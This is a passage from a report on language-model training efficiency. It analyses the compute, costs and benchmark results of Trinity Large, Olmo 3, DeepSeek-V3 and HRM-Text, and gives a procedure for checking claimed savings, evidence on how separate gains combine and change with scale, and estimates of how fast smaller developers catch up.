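5. It made the first six layers dense instead of the first three.
6. It stopped tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same training sequence.

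The old balancing rule changed every expert's bias by the same amount at each step, however far the expert was from its fair share of tokens, so the biases kept overshooting. The new rule scales the change by tanh(2v), where v is the expert's shortfall as a fraction of the average load. An expert that receives no tokens gets 96% of the largest possible change, one that is 10% short gets 20%, and one that is 1% short gets 2%. The program also averages recent changes to smooth out noise.

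The run then stayed stable to the end, but the team had no time to find out which change had fixed it. The third change, a penalty, had no effect at first because a bug set its weight to zero. The team switched it on partway through the run, when the output scores kept growing. Another developer who wants the same stability has to copy all the changes, including some that may do nothing. One of these, the switch to 16 bits, slows training.

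### A tenth of the rated speed

Training Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion tokens). The Decoder reports that the run lasted 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs, which is 1.6 million GPU-hours. Each GPU therefore averaged about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 10% of the B300's 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵.

The formula leaves out the computation of attention scores, which adds at most a fifth with this design and sequence length. It's also unclear whether the 33 days include the ten bad days. If they do, the successful run took 23 days and reached 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, still only about 15% of the peak.

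Much of the shortfall probably came from using new hardware, as this was one of the first large runs on B300s. Early versions of PyTorch, the software underneath Arcee's training code, did not fully support the chip, and later versions ran slowly on it. The team searched for a version that worked well, and a later upgrade made training about 5% faster. GPUs also failed intermittently, and the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs.

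Sparsity also lowers speed, as in the Amazon tests, so Arcee chose fewer, larger experts. But DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture of experts, averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on H800s, whose peak is less than half the B300's. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8 bits and wrote much of its own software for a chip it knew well.

The dense model Olmo 3 32B reached about 30% of its chips' 16-bit peak, including time lost to interruptions. At a third of that utilization, a sevenfold reduction in operations, like the Ling team's, would reduce GPU time only about 2.3-fold.

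### What the $20 million paid for

VentureBeat reported that Arcee trained the model for about $20 million over 33 days. According to an Arcee statement quoted by Interconnects, that sum covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) also reports that it covers the company's entire 2025 line-up. The fourth model is presumably the dense 4.5-billion-parameter model Arcee released in July 2025. If the full $20 million had gone to the 33-day run, Arcee would have paid $12 per GPU-hour, four times the H100 price used so far. At an assumed $5 per B300-hour, the run would account for about $8 million.

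Even this broad figure omits some costs. Arcee planned another month of reinforcement learning after the January release, for the version that became Trinity-Large-Thinking. It had largely stopped selling to customers so that its researchers could concentrate on training, and the $20 million doesn't include the lost revenue. Arcee also used other people's work for free, including Muon, DeepSeek's balancing method and the open-source training code it modified.

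Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said the spending was 65% to 70% of the company's capital. Arcee could not have paid for a second attempt, so it applied six repairs together instead of testing them.

### How good Trinity Large is

The base model scored 82.6 on MMLU, 66.0 on the harder MMLU-Pro and 43.9 on GPQA. Sirovatka and colleagues consider its results competitive with those of GLM-4.5 Base, a Z.ai model with about 2.5 times as many active parameters. Arcee first released a chat version with only light post-training. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* compares it with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from 2025:

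| Test | Trinity Large Preview | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GPQA | 63.3 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.0 | 19.3 |

Reasoning training made a large difference. In January, Atkins said that an unfinished reasoning version scored in the mid-eighties on AIME 2025 and about 75 on GPQA. Qwen3 32B scored lower on both, at 70.9 and 67.3 respectively, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored higher on GPQA, at 87.9.

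Open models have improved since then. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists two models from September 2026 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 48.6, and K2-Horizon, which is close to Trinity Large in size, scored 37.8. McQuade said that month that Arcee still aimed to catch up with Chinese open models, specifically Z.ai's GLM Flash. Investors nevertheless valued Arcee at more than $1 billion.

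### Olmo 3 and the cost of getting there

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, took a more conservative approach. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes dense models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 published their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Training the larger model on about 5.8 trillion tokens took 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Trinity Large.

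Ai2's headline comparison is with Qwen3 32B, which has the same number of parameters but trained on six times as many tokens:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| MATH | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| MMLU | 86.4 | 88.8 |
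| GPQA | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo does better than Qwen in mathematics and at following instructions, and worse in programming, logic puzzles and science. It reached this level with about one-sixth of the training tokens, which is an achievement, but a smaller one than it sounds. By the refitted scaling law, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens instead of 5.8 trillion lowers the loss by only about 0.02, so Qwen's extra text was unlikely to give it a large lead.

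The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model 2.5 times as efficiently as Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, measured in GPU-hours per token. This figure compares training speed, not how much the models learned from each token.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, from the start of training to the first reasoning version. The estimate includes crashes, repeated fine-tuning runs and testing, but not the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. It also excludes the 3.1 version in the table, which took another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, or about $226,000 at the same rate.

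Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the GPU time for the whole Olmo 3 family:

| Use | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million (H100) | $3.0 million |
| Experiments, tuning and failed runs | 6.85 million (H100) | $13.7 million |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.87 million (AMD MI250X) | Not comparable |

Development therefore took 82% of the H100 time, in line with Denain and Wu's estimates for companies. Its share was 68.5% in pretraining, 97.5% in mid-training and data mixing, and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. Each added stage has its own settings to test. Morrison and colleagues had measured a development share of about half for earlier models with simpler training.

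Reasoning also increased the compute needed for the final runs. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 96,561 GPU-hours, compared with 7,128 for the ordinary chat model, not counting a fine-tuning stage the two shared. Most of the energy went into generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The GPUs that updated the parameters spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for those attempts.

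Arcee's and Ai2's projects probably cost similar amounts. Arcee's figure is $20 million and Ai2's is $2.75 million, but Ai2's excludes development. With development included, Ai2's H100 time comes to $16.7 million, before salaries and data generation.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

This kind of confusion became common with DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million, or 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours at $2 each. When its reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention a month later, many commentators compared this figure with US companies' entire AI budgets. But the figure covered only the official training run, and DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. If development took the same share of GPU time as it did for Olmo 3, the total would be about $31 million, still excluding salaries.

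| | DeepSeek-V3 | Olmo 3 32B | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | 671 billion, 37 billion | 32 billion, all active | 400 billion, 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Published cost | $5.6 million | $2.75 million | $20 million |
| Cost counted | GPU time for the final run | GPU time from the start of training to the first reasoning version | Compute, salaries, data and operations for four models |
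| Cost omitted | Experiments, salaries, data | Experiments, salaries, data generation, later reinforcement learning | Later reinforcement learning, lost revenue, borrowed research |
| GPQA score | 59.1 | 57.5 (version 3.1) | 63.3 (Preview), about 75 (unfinished reasoning version) |

### Which results have a known cause

None of these projects trained a second full-size model with one technique removed. Trinity Large has no full-size counterpart trained with AdamW, on unrewritten text or with dense layers throughout, so its scores can't show how much Muon, synthetic data or sparsity contributed. Evidence for those techniques has to come from the controlled studies in earlier sections. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 32B differ in their text, their post-training and the models they learned from, so the whole saving in tokens can't be attributed to better data selection.

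Some smaller results do have a clear cause. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points on following instructions and by 5 to 6 on complex reasoning, compared with the same models just before that stage. Arcee found that Trinity Nano scored 0.55 instead of 0.38 at retrieving facts from a 128,000-token text after training on sequences twice that long. Arcee also tested a tokenizer that split English text into 29% fewer tokens, but dropped the tokenizer after seeing no improvement in the model.

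Partway through the large run, Arcee also changed how its training program read documents. The program had been reading long documents from start to finish, so a single document could dominate part of a batch. After the change, it drew pieces at random from thousands of open documents. In a small controlled test, this reduced the imbalance within batches by 46% and lowered the loss. In the large run, the variation in loss from step to step fell by a factor of 2.4, but the team had changed the data mix at the same time.

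Olmo 3 and Trinity Large used similar amounts of compute. Trinity's base model scored 66.0 on MMLU-Pro to Olmo's 49.7, but Olmo's scored higher on the reasoning tasks of BBH, 77.6 to 65.7. The Ling team's mixture of experts was also weaker on BBH than a dense model. Sparsity may explain Trinity's lower BBH score too, but Arcee and Ai2 trained on different text and may have prompted their models differently.

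## Checking whether a claimed saving is real

Developers rarely train a full-size model twice to measure what one technique saves, so most claimed savings come from smaller comparisons. Many of these favour the new method. Gundlach and colleagues surveyed published estimates and found that papers proposing a technique generally report much larger gains than later papers that include it as one of several baselines.

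### A procedure for judging a claim

1. Identify what the technique saves: FLOP, GPU-hours, dollars, tokens or parameters.
2. Check that the experimenters tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, with its own learning rate, batch size and weight decay.
3. Check that both models trained on the same text and took the same tests. If the technique is a change of text, everything else should stay the same.
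4. Add the compute for teachers, generated text and failed runs, then decide which of these costs the team would pay itself.
5. Look for at least three runs of each method with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the text.
6. Look for at least three model sizes. A line fits any two points, so two sizes can't show whether a trend is bending.
7. Look for test questions in the training text.
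8. Compare the models on tests that the developer didn't use to choose the recipe.

A claimed saving often combines several kinds of saving. Matching GPT-2 with nanochat costs about $73, while training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold difference. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. A team that rents the same GPUs as its competitors gains no advantage over them from cheaper hardware.

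Tuning alone can create or remove a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that plain gradient descent trained transformers very badly with batches above 128 sequences. With a batch of 64, high momentum and no weight decay, it needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW.

Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a more than 30-fold saving for a developer who downloads the teacher, but one who has to train both models uses 103% of the original compute.

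Random seeds matter most for small gains. Suppose repeated runs of one recipe have losses with a standard deviation of 0.005. A new method lowers the average loss by 0.01, which is a gain of about 1.2 near the worked example. With three runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.005 × √(2/3), or about 0.004, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.4. With one run of each, the experiment couldn't show whether the method helps at all.

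The usual check for contamination, meaning test questions in the training text, searches for long runs of identical tokens. It misses reworded or translated questions. Testing on newly written questions avoids this problem, but the scores are comparable only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. If new arithmetic problems use larger numbers, scores will fall even for a model that has memorized nothing.

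A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without contamination, by choosing the text or settings that raise the model's score. Even an honest choice of benchmark affects the result. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than models trained on an older corpus of web pages. The test was a set of fairly easy English questions, on which knowledge of patents or code helps little. A legal-technology company might rank the Pile higher.

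### How separate gains combine

In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or newer version, and trained each variant on 20 tokens per parameter with at least three learning rates. They measured each gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach.

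| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the model tracks word order) | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the non-linear step in the feed-forward network) | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula, RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

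They then built a "retro" transformer that reversed changes to the normalization, position encoding, non-linear step and learning-rate schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. With the switch from LSTMs to transformers included, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times, the comparison given at the start of this report.

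Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a recipe are suited to one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swapped only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern transformer may exaggerate how much the newer component helped.

The size of the shortfall depends partly on how the gains are measured. The combined gains come from curves fitted to many model sizes. With individual training curves, the gain from the four transformer changes is 2.7 instead of 1.33, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and the gain over the LSTM is 5.9.

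In a separate check at a larger scale, Patel and Han combined seven model recipes with seven text corpora, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the largest budget, the newest corpus gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these should give a 44-fold gain, but the measured joint gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

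Patel and Han nevertheless describe improvements in recipe and corpus as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That analysis used one run per combination at a single budget. It shows that no recipe needs a particular corpus to work, but it doesn't establish that compute gains multiply.

Suppose a team reads about three techniques with claimed gains of 3, 2 and 1.3, which multiply to 7.8. In the LSTM comparison, the logarithm of the measured gain was 2.07, or 67% of the predicted 3.08. With the same shortfall, the three techniques would give a combined gain of 7.8^0.67, or about 4. Using Patel and Han's figure of 71%, the gain would be 4.3.

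This calculation is illustrative, because no general rule gives the percentage. Two filters that remove the same junk pages may save no more together than one does alone, while a better filter and a faster attention program may keep almost all of their separate gains when combined. A budget that works only if the gain is 7.8 is therefore risky. The team should test all three techniques together on its scaling ladder.

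### Constant gains and gains that change with scale

The single-component tests used only one model size. To see how gains change with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The smallest had about 1.6 million parameters, and the largest had 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also improved the LSTM baseline by dropping a regularization method that earlier LSTM researchers had recommended, which lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

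They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the rest to a power of compute. For the LSTM, the reducible loss shrank as C^−0.067, and for the modern transformer as C^−0.093. Setting the loss of an LSTM trained on C equal to that of a transformer trained on C/f gives

f ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. By these fits, the advantage is about 7-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 14-fold at 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023.

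The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089 and the modern transformer's was 0.093, close enough that the study treats the gain from the later changes as constant across scales. AdamW's lead over plain gradient descent also changed little with scale. But the constant gain is an approximation. If the small difference between the exponents is real, the gain from the later changes would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

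How a gain changes with scale determines what a team can learn from a cheap trial:

| Gain as compute grows | Examples | What a small trial shows |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | Position encoding, type of non-linear step | About the right gain |
| Grows | Transformers over LSTMs, mixtures of experts | Too small a gain |
| Shrinks | Strict data filtering, Muon in larger models | Too large a gain |

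Gains that grow with scale also change the explanation of the field's past progress. Multiplying the factor of 352 by 3.7 for the switch to Chinchilla's split and by 2.6 for all the roughly constant gains gives about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Most of the apparent progress would then come from using two old changes at ever larger scale. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress of only about 20-fold.

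### How far to trust the extrapolation

All these experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia GPU. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. If the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% can move the 3,360 figure as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The training texts were also only 128 tokens long, too short to show much of what transformers do well. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

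Ho, whose estimate the study set out to explain, replied for Epoch AI. Ho accepts that gains that grow with scale probably explain much of the measured progress, but calls the extrapolation heroic and doesn't want to rely on one paper. Ho also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and instead used a threefold gain from the literature.

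Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study by Gundlach and colleagues understates the importance of scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, whereas the Ling team measured a gain of about sevenfold in its large comparison. Forethought cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The Ling team and this other study both found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

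A commenter on Byrnes's article listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot that the study had not tested, including compressed attention and Muon. A co-author of the study replied that they fall outside the period it covers, which ends in mid-2023. The study is good evidence that some gains grow with scale and that separate gains don't simply multiply, but it is weak evidence about the size of any gain in a run costing millions of dollars. It also provides little evidence about the techniques a team would choose between today.

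### HRM-Text and the 432-fold saving

In May 2026, the company Sapient Intelligence announced a saving far larger than any in the controlled studies above. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch in 46 hours on 16 H100s, for $1,472 at $2 per GPU-hour. The paper reports that the model performs competitively with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters while using 96 to 432 times less training compute.

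The model has two blocks of layers, each with about half the parameters. For each token, it runs one block three times and the other once, then repeats the whole cycle. It therefore does about four times as much computation per token as an ordinary model of its size, in both training and use. It was trained only on instructions paired with responses, and the loss counted only the response. While processing an instruction, the model can also look ahead to later words in it, which ordinary language models can't do.

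The figure of 96 comes from the comparison with Google's Gemma 3 4B, and 432 from the one with Qwen3.5 2B. The second row of this table is a control from the same paper, an ordinary transformer trained with the same text, loss and attention pattern and the same amount of compute:

| Model | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | MMLU | DROP (reading) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 1 | 60.7 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
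| Ordinary transformer 1B | 1 | 53.2 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 38.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 162 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 252 | 65.8 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 432 | 64.5 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

The ordinary transformer beats Llama 3.2 3B on six of the paper's eight tests. It achieves a 162-fold saving by the paper's own count without using the new design, so most of the headline saving must come from something else.

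The new design seems to help. A 0.6-billion-parameter version, trained with half the compute, scored slightly higher than the ordinary 1-billion-parameter transformer on GSM8K (78.4), MATH (50.3) and DROP (78.1). That suggests the design is a little over twice as compute-efficient on these tests. Changing the loss and the attention pattern made a bigger difference on GSM8K than the new design did, raising the ordinary transformer's score from 48.4 to 75.1.

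The rest of the saving probably comes from the training text, so the claim fails the third step of the procedure. Llama, Gemma and Qwen trained on trillions of tokens of general text, which also prepares them for programming and other work that the eight tests don't measure. HRM-Text trained on exercises much closer to the tests. Its sources include OpenMathInstruct-2, which was developed from the official training questions for GSM8K and MATH, and FLAN, which contains training questions for DROP. Training on such questions is legitimate, but it makes the scores a poor guide to general ability.

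Other models generated part of this text, and the 10²¹ FLOP figure excludes the compute they used. Generating 10 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model, for example, would take 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost two-thirds as much as the training run. A team that downloads the finished datasets doesn't need to spend this compute. The claimed saving in tokens, up to 900-fold, compares HRM-Text's 40 billion unique tokens with the total number Qwen trained on. Counting repeated text, HRM-Text trained on 60 billion tokens, which reduces the saving to up to 600-fold.

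Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by searching the training text for runs of 13 and 20 tokens from the test questions. The 13-token search found possible contamination in DROP, where 31% of the questions had at least 80% of their tokens in matching runs. The model scored 85.5 on those questions and 81.1 on the clean ones, so copied text explains little of its lead on that test. This method would not find reworded questions.

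The paper reports one HRM-Text run at each of two sizes and gives a single learning rate, so the ordinary transformers may have been less well tuned. Huang (2026) repeated the 1-billion-parameter run on 16 H200s in about 38 hours and got matching scores. This makes a lucky run or a reporting error unlikely, but doesn't test the comparison with other models. ARC Prize independently tested an earlier HRM model for solving puzzles and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in its place (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*). This gives some reason for caution about the design.

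A small team could run the missing comparison by training Gemma 3 4B further on the same 60 billion tokens. This would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost about $3,000 at the rental rate used so far. If Gemma scored well above HRM-Text, a team that wanted a model for these tasks would do better to start from the free model than to pretrain its own.

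## How much of the gap with the largest developers efficiency closes

Savings that hold up under these checks usually reduce compute by a factor of one to ten. The largest developers have at least ten times as much compute as smaller ones, and often thousands of times as much. Comparing finished models from many developers gives an idea of how much of that gap efficiency can close.

### What 809 models show

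Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the MMLU-Pro scores and training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this formula:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + model.

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures what one company does better than others, and the model term is whatever remains. By this formula, if a large developer's model scores 70%, an equally efficient developer's model with a tenth of the compute scores about 51%.

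Any term converts into a compute factor when it is divided by 0.79 and 10 is raised to the result. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Matching a model from the last period would therefore have taken about 7.5 times as much compute in the first period (10^(0.69/0.79)).

| Source of difference | Compute factor |
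|---|---|
| Progress shared by all developers | 7.5 |
| Most efficient developer compared with small developers | 61 |
| Efficient and inefficient models from the same developer (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 |
| Growth in compute of the best model | Nearly 5,000 |

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they base their headline figure of 80 to 90% on these two results. On the formula's scale, the best score rose by 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted.

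Efficiency mattered much more for models that only had to reach a modest score. Among the main developers, the least compute used to reach a corrected score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. A corrected score of 15% means answering about 24% of the questions correctly, compared with about 10% by guessing.

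### How well those figures hold up

Closed developers rarely publish their compute, so the study uses outside estimates for them. It puts GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 4, the part of the rise due to compute would shrink from 2.9 to 2.2. The effect of a tenfold increase in compute is also uncertain. It was 0.47 instead of 0.79 when Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula to 61 large models from the main developers. With both changes, compute would explain about half of the rise. It would still be the largest single factor, but the data don't support an estimate as precise as 80 to 90%.

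Nearly all of the 7.5-fold shared gain came between the first and middle periods. Among the main developers alone, the shared gain was about 2.2-fold, and that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

Differences between developers depend heavily on what the compute figure includes. Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient by this measure, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. The study calculates each model's compute as 6ND, which leaves out the compute used to train any teacher model. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model that had trained on 8 trillion tokens.

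Training that larger model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If Minitron's figure included this, the compute needed for the modest score would have risen almost sixfold instead of falling 50-fold. A team that downloads the larger model doesn't have to train it, but does have to run it as the teacher. Running it over Minitron's 94 billion distillation tokens adds 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which cuts the saving to about 24-fold.

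The study also relies mainly on one benchmark. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer. Adding ten of them made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute, although training compute remained the main factor. Most of the 809 models are variants of 211 base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would.

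### Inventing, copying and learning from rivals

A statistical comparison can't show whether a developer with a tenth of the compute could do better in future. To address this question, Epoch AI examined in April 2026 whether each of three ways to catch up helps the developer with less compute more than it helps its rivals.

One way for smaller developers to narrow the gap is to invent better methods. Scarce compute forces a team to be economical, and a risky idea costs less to try on a small run than on a very large one. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and developers with more of it can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore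 thinks developers with more compute, if anything, have the advantage in inventing new methods.

Copying a method is faster than inventing it and avoids many failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a copier still has to find out what works and train a model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Large developers also read smaller developers' papers and hire their staff.

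Training on rivals' output helps followers most, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. Leading developers could limit this by withholding their best models or offering them only to selected customers. A follower also needs to do its own reinforcement learning and have the training environments for it. Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably don't make up for a tenfold compute gap, but it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

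Some pairs of models seem to contradict this conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. Grok 4 scored 147 with far more compute than either.

However, Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, and Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 154. The comparison shows that a developer can match an older model with a tenth of the compute, which is much easier than matching the current one. The comparison also covers only training runs, while Epoch AI's conclusion is about a developer's whole compute budget, including experiments.

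### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, estimates this most directly. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it identifies the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold fall per year, and the median gives 16-fold. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year.

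*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty. Its estimates of efficiency gains are broadly consistent with those of earlier studies, though higher. One influential earlier estimate was about threefold a year. The paper's main analysis leaves out distilled models because the compute used in the final training run doesn't fully show what it took to produce them. MIRI includes them because followers can and do learn from existing models. MIRI's definition is more useful for a smaller developer with access to a teacher model, but it overstates how much methods have improved across the field.

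Both approaches have too little data. Epoch AI found published estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Trend lines like MIRI's are often fitted to only a handful of models and sometimes imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold. Statistical models avoid some of this noise but need assumptions, for example that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could make an estimate up to nine times too high. Developers also tune newer models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

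Differences between developers can also look like progress over time. Two weeks before GPT-5 came out, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 235B that scored four points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, with about one-fourteenth of the estimated compute. Kimi K2.5 therefore had to improve only slightly on another Chinese developer's model. Comparing Kimi K2.5 directly with GPT-5 would greatly overstate the progress made in the six months between them.

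The disagreement matters a great deal for planning. Suppose a team keeps the size of its training run fixed and waits for better methods until it can match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The waiting time is the logarithm of the compute gap divided by the logarithm of the annual gain:

| Team's compute | Gap | Gain of 3 a year | Gain of 10 a year | Gain of 60 a year |
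|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the target | 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| $50 million run | 21 times | 2.8 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| $500,000 run | 2,100 times | 7 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| $5,000 run | 210,000 times | 11 years | 5.3 years | 3 years |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic. Some methods save less at small scale, and a model with a few billion parameters may never hold as much knowledge as the target. Cheaper hardware would shorten all the times somewhat.

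### Whether the two sides converge

While a smaller developer catches up with an old model, the leader builds new ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage will nevertheless shrink. They use a scaling law of the form

L = 1.7 + 1070 C^−0.155,

where C is effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Better hardware and methods raise everyone's effective compute each year, while the leader also spends more. But the second term approaches zero for both sides, so the difference between their losses must eventually shrink as well. If both start with the same budget, the leader's advantage peaks after about three years with the paper's growth rates and then declines.

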